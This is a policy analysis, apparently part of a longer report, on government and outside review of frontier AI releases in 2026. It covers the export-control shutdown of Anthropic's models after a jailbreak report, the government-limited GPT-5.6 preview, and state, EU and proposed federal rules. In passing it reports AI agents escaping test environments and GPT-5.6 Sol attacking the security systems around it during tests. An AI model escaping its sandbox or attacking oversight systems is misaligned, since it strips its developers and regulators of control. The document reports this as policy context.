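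The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. This is plausible, because employees who know that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an assessor, but not exactly which messages were unacceptable, will probably avoid sending any that might be. The SAG and the SSC could also learn less if staff become more careful about what they put in writing. There is no public evidence yet of how much less employees are saying.

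The approved list that OpenAI introduced for the embedded assessors a month later could help, because employees on it have explicit permission to talk, which Korbak thought he had. The list may make matters worse for everyone else, because an engineer who contacts Apollo about a problem must accept that Apollo will involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly.

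## When governments and required auditors do the reviewing

A company can ignore an outside assessor's advice and switch to a friendlier assessor the next year, but it has much less freedom to refuse a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both cases are relevant to Jackson's argument that governments should decide whether a model is safe to release.

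They are also the clearest known examples of a reviewer changing a release. Anthropic's models were already in use, OpenAI had planned an open launch, and both companies publicly objected to what the government wanted, so there is little doubt what they would have done otherwise. It is much harder to tell whether the government had good reasons.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners who defend software. In the weeks before the launch, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

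The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model in any country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

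The evidence seems to have come from Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

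If those tests are right, Amazon found a gap in the safeguards, but it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government hasn't published its own analysis. But Amazon had the original report and could have contradicted a false account, so Anthropic's version is probably accurate.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the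 military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds depend on treating a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export, which is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it.

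The government's best reply is that a foreign company can extract much of the technology by training its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers. But under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the US doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The military intelligence rule also applies only to listed countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June.

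Just Security had earlier predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system without plausible backing in statute. But the government lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began, apparently before any court had ruled on them. The order had already changed the release, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court would have taken far longer. An official with a weak legal case can therefore influence a launch more than a review body with a carefully drafted veto.

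### What changed, and why the government acted

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms included proactively looking for security risks, helping develop standards for future models and reporting malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to any model that significantly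 advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards.

The government therefore caused a temporary withdrawal and an added safeguard. The safeguard probably did little for public safety if attackers could get the same help from Kimi. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain for this reason. The early access may prove more useful, since it applies to models whose abilities nobody else has yet.

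The government's motive is disputed. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust. On this account, officials were judging the company as much as the model. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this history leaves little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, though it concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

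The security concern was probably real, because the government restored access after Anthropic fixed the reported flaw and soon restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it had no such feud. Hostility may still help explain why it chose such a severe measure, since the Commerce Department didn't restrict other models that could do the same things. Anthropic also says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department either didn't ask its best-qualified staff first or overruled them.

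The legal tool also fitted the problem badly. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the letter didn't stop Americans from using Fable 5. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which was already restricted to people defending software, so some defenders lost access for two weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The case shows about as clearly as possible that an outside authority can change a release, but it is a poor example of safety review.

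### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch on 26 June, and had expected it might have to stagger the release. The White House cybersecurity and science policy offices then asked it to start with a small set of partners. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

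OpenAI's own results partly supported that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while writing only about a third as much text. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company's rules therefore allowed a launch with safeguards, but the government applied a stricter standard.

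The GPT-5.6 preview started with about 20 companies, each approved by the government, which was tighter than OpenAI had anticipated (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). He publicly announced a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". His statement is better evidence of a reviewer's influence than anything OpenAI has published about its Safety Advisory Group.

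No published order or statute compelled OpenAI to cooperate. According to Fortune (2026), the company described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the government had shut down Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably have feared the same treatment if it refused. OpenAI said it didn't believe this process "should become the long-term default" and that cooperating was the quickest route to a general release.

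CAISI carried out more tests, OpenAI met officials, and on 7 July the administration gave the company a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The general release followed two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Outside experts kept attacking the safeguards during the preview, but no public account seems to identify a safeguard that OpenAI added because of the government's tests. OpenAI still rated all three models High in cybersecurity and biology, one level below Critical, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). So the government delayed the release, temporarily restricted access, and probably learned more about the model, but may have approved it unchanged.

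### Thirty days of access and the charge of secret licensing

Both interventions came within weeks of a presidential order that disclaimed any intention of licensing AI. In May, President Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days.

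*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, sets out a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered.
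3. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the first limited release, so the public could wait much longer. The order doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage lasts or allow the government to extend it. It also states that the section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

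The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unpublished in October. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or what a developer has to show.

Critics across the political spectrum say this is effectively licensing. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological progress, predicted this when Trump signed the order and said in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved the prediction correct. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. Officials influence the standards, the early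 customers and the release date, and the treatment of Anthropic shows what might happen to a company that refuses.

In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, two people familiar with the matter say officials decide which companies get the newest models, while a White House official says the White House doesn't approve releases. That denial is hard to reconcile with a list of approved customers and a "green light" for GPT-5.6. It is much less certain whether the same process has applied to every major model since then, because the government doesn't publish a list of its reviews.

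GPT-6 Astra is a reason for caution about how powerful and reliable outside review is. The US government was among the first to get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions, but there seems to be no public evidence that officials changed the release. OpenAI itself later dropped GPT-6.1, apparently without a government order. An outside authority can clearly change a release, but a company can also do so on its own, and nobody has shown that outside authorities do so consistently.

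### What California and the European Union require

Two laws already in force give outsiders some power over frontier developers. Both laws rely mainly on a company's own review but make it harder for the company to abandon or hide that review.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. When they launch a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company may weaken its framework but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't let the state block a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

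The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, they release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they send a report on it to the European Commission's AI Office. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searches and can't find anyone qualified.

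Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue would earn enough to cover California's maximum penalty for one violation in less than half an hour, while the European maximum would take about 11 days. An executive deciding whether to defy reviewers would take only the European penalty seriously, although a state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

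There seems to be no public case of the Commission using its new powers to stop a release. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments. The investigations could expose a gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such tests as research, which would give the Commission power over a release but not over the dangerous work before it.

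### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

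The accord turns the kind of outside assessment that Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged for themselves into a shared commitment with a deadline. It is still voluntary, however, and its effect on releases depends on several things that no public account seems to settle:

- Whether auditors will examine each model before release, or only check the company's procedures once or twice a year.
- Which models, records and employees they will have access to.
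- Whether an unfavourable opinion goes to the company's executives, its board, the government or the public.
- Whether such an opinion delays anything.
- Who counts as independent, given that the companies do the hiring.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors will start work before the minimum standards are due. Auditors normally compare what a company does with a standard, so for the first month they may have to use the companies' own policies, which differ from one another and which the companies can rewrite.

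An audit of internal controls would still catch some failures, such as Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India. But the same auditor could give a clean report to a company whose reviewers had approved a dangerous model on time and with the required signatures. Judging whether the model should have been released requires different expertise, and probably a different auditor.

### Bills that would make review binding

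By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *Transformer* compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards.

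Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a developer could no longer launch just because officials hadn't objected in time. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a model long before launch. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

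The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Companies would then pay for more of the harm their models cause, so their own reviewers could persuade them to delay deployment more often, even if an evaluator never blocked anything.

| Rule | What it requires around a release | Power to stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
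|---|---|---|---|
| California's transparency law | A published framework and risk summary | No | In force |
| EU AI Act | Tests and risk reduction, with a report under the code of practice | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Enforcement powers since August |
| June executive order | Optional access of up to 30 days | None in the order; pressure and export controls in practice | In use; framework secret |
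| September accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | None announced | Auditors due by 31 December |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Yes | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft |

### Political misuse, weak expertise and delay

The events of June make the objection about political misuse hard to dismiss. A president who controls releases could favour a company he likes, punish one he doesn't, or demand changes to what a model says. In Conner's example, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody else knows because the rules are secret. The James Madison Institute argues more broadly that if the government is all that stands between a company and its revenue, it can extract concessions, and that a reasonable first demand makes it easier to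 impose an unreasonable one later.

Supporters of government review mostly respond by proposing procedural safeguards. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes public criteria for which models officials review, a fixed list of possible decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal. She points out that export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government's methods have stayed classified. Conner wants courts, and possibly Congress, to be able to reverse a restriction.

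These protections would have helped Anthropic, which couldn't properly answer a concern that nobody had put in writing. They would help less against subtle favouritism, such as testing one company's model more slowly than another's, though publishing how long each review took would at least reveal such delays. Having no statute is also worse than it looks, because officials have already used such power informally.

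Commerce's shutdown of two models suggests that the government's expertise is weak, because the technique that prompted it apparently worked no better than asking a less capable model. Developers also know their own systems best and can outbid the government for people who understand them. But CAISI and the UK's institute have staff who can test frontier models, and the NSA knows things about foreign attackers that a company doesn't. Commerce's decision may therefore have come more from ignoring expertise than from lacking it. De Mooy reports that soon after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the government's competence or correct its mistakes.

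The government's reviews may also be too narrow. The June order's tests cover cybersecurity, and officials were reportedly worried about what an attacker might do with GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol itself often attacked the security systems around it. Nothing public shows whether the government had looked for such behaviour before approving the model.

Delay also does harm. OpenAI complained that restricted access keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could let Chinese rivals win. But the public waited only 13 days for GPT-5.6, and the government might have shortened that wait by settling its requirements during the month it had already spent with the model.

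De Mooy would also set a maximum review period, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it could turn a shortage of staff into automatic approval. If an agency had 12 models to review and only enough qualified reviewers to finish 8 in time, developers could release the other 4 without a completed review. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, those 4 would have to wait, however safe they were.
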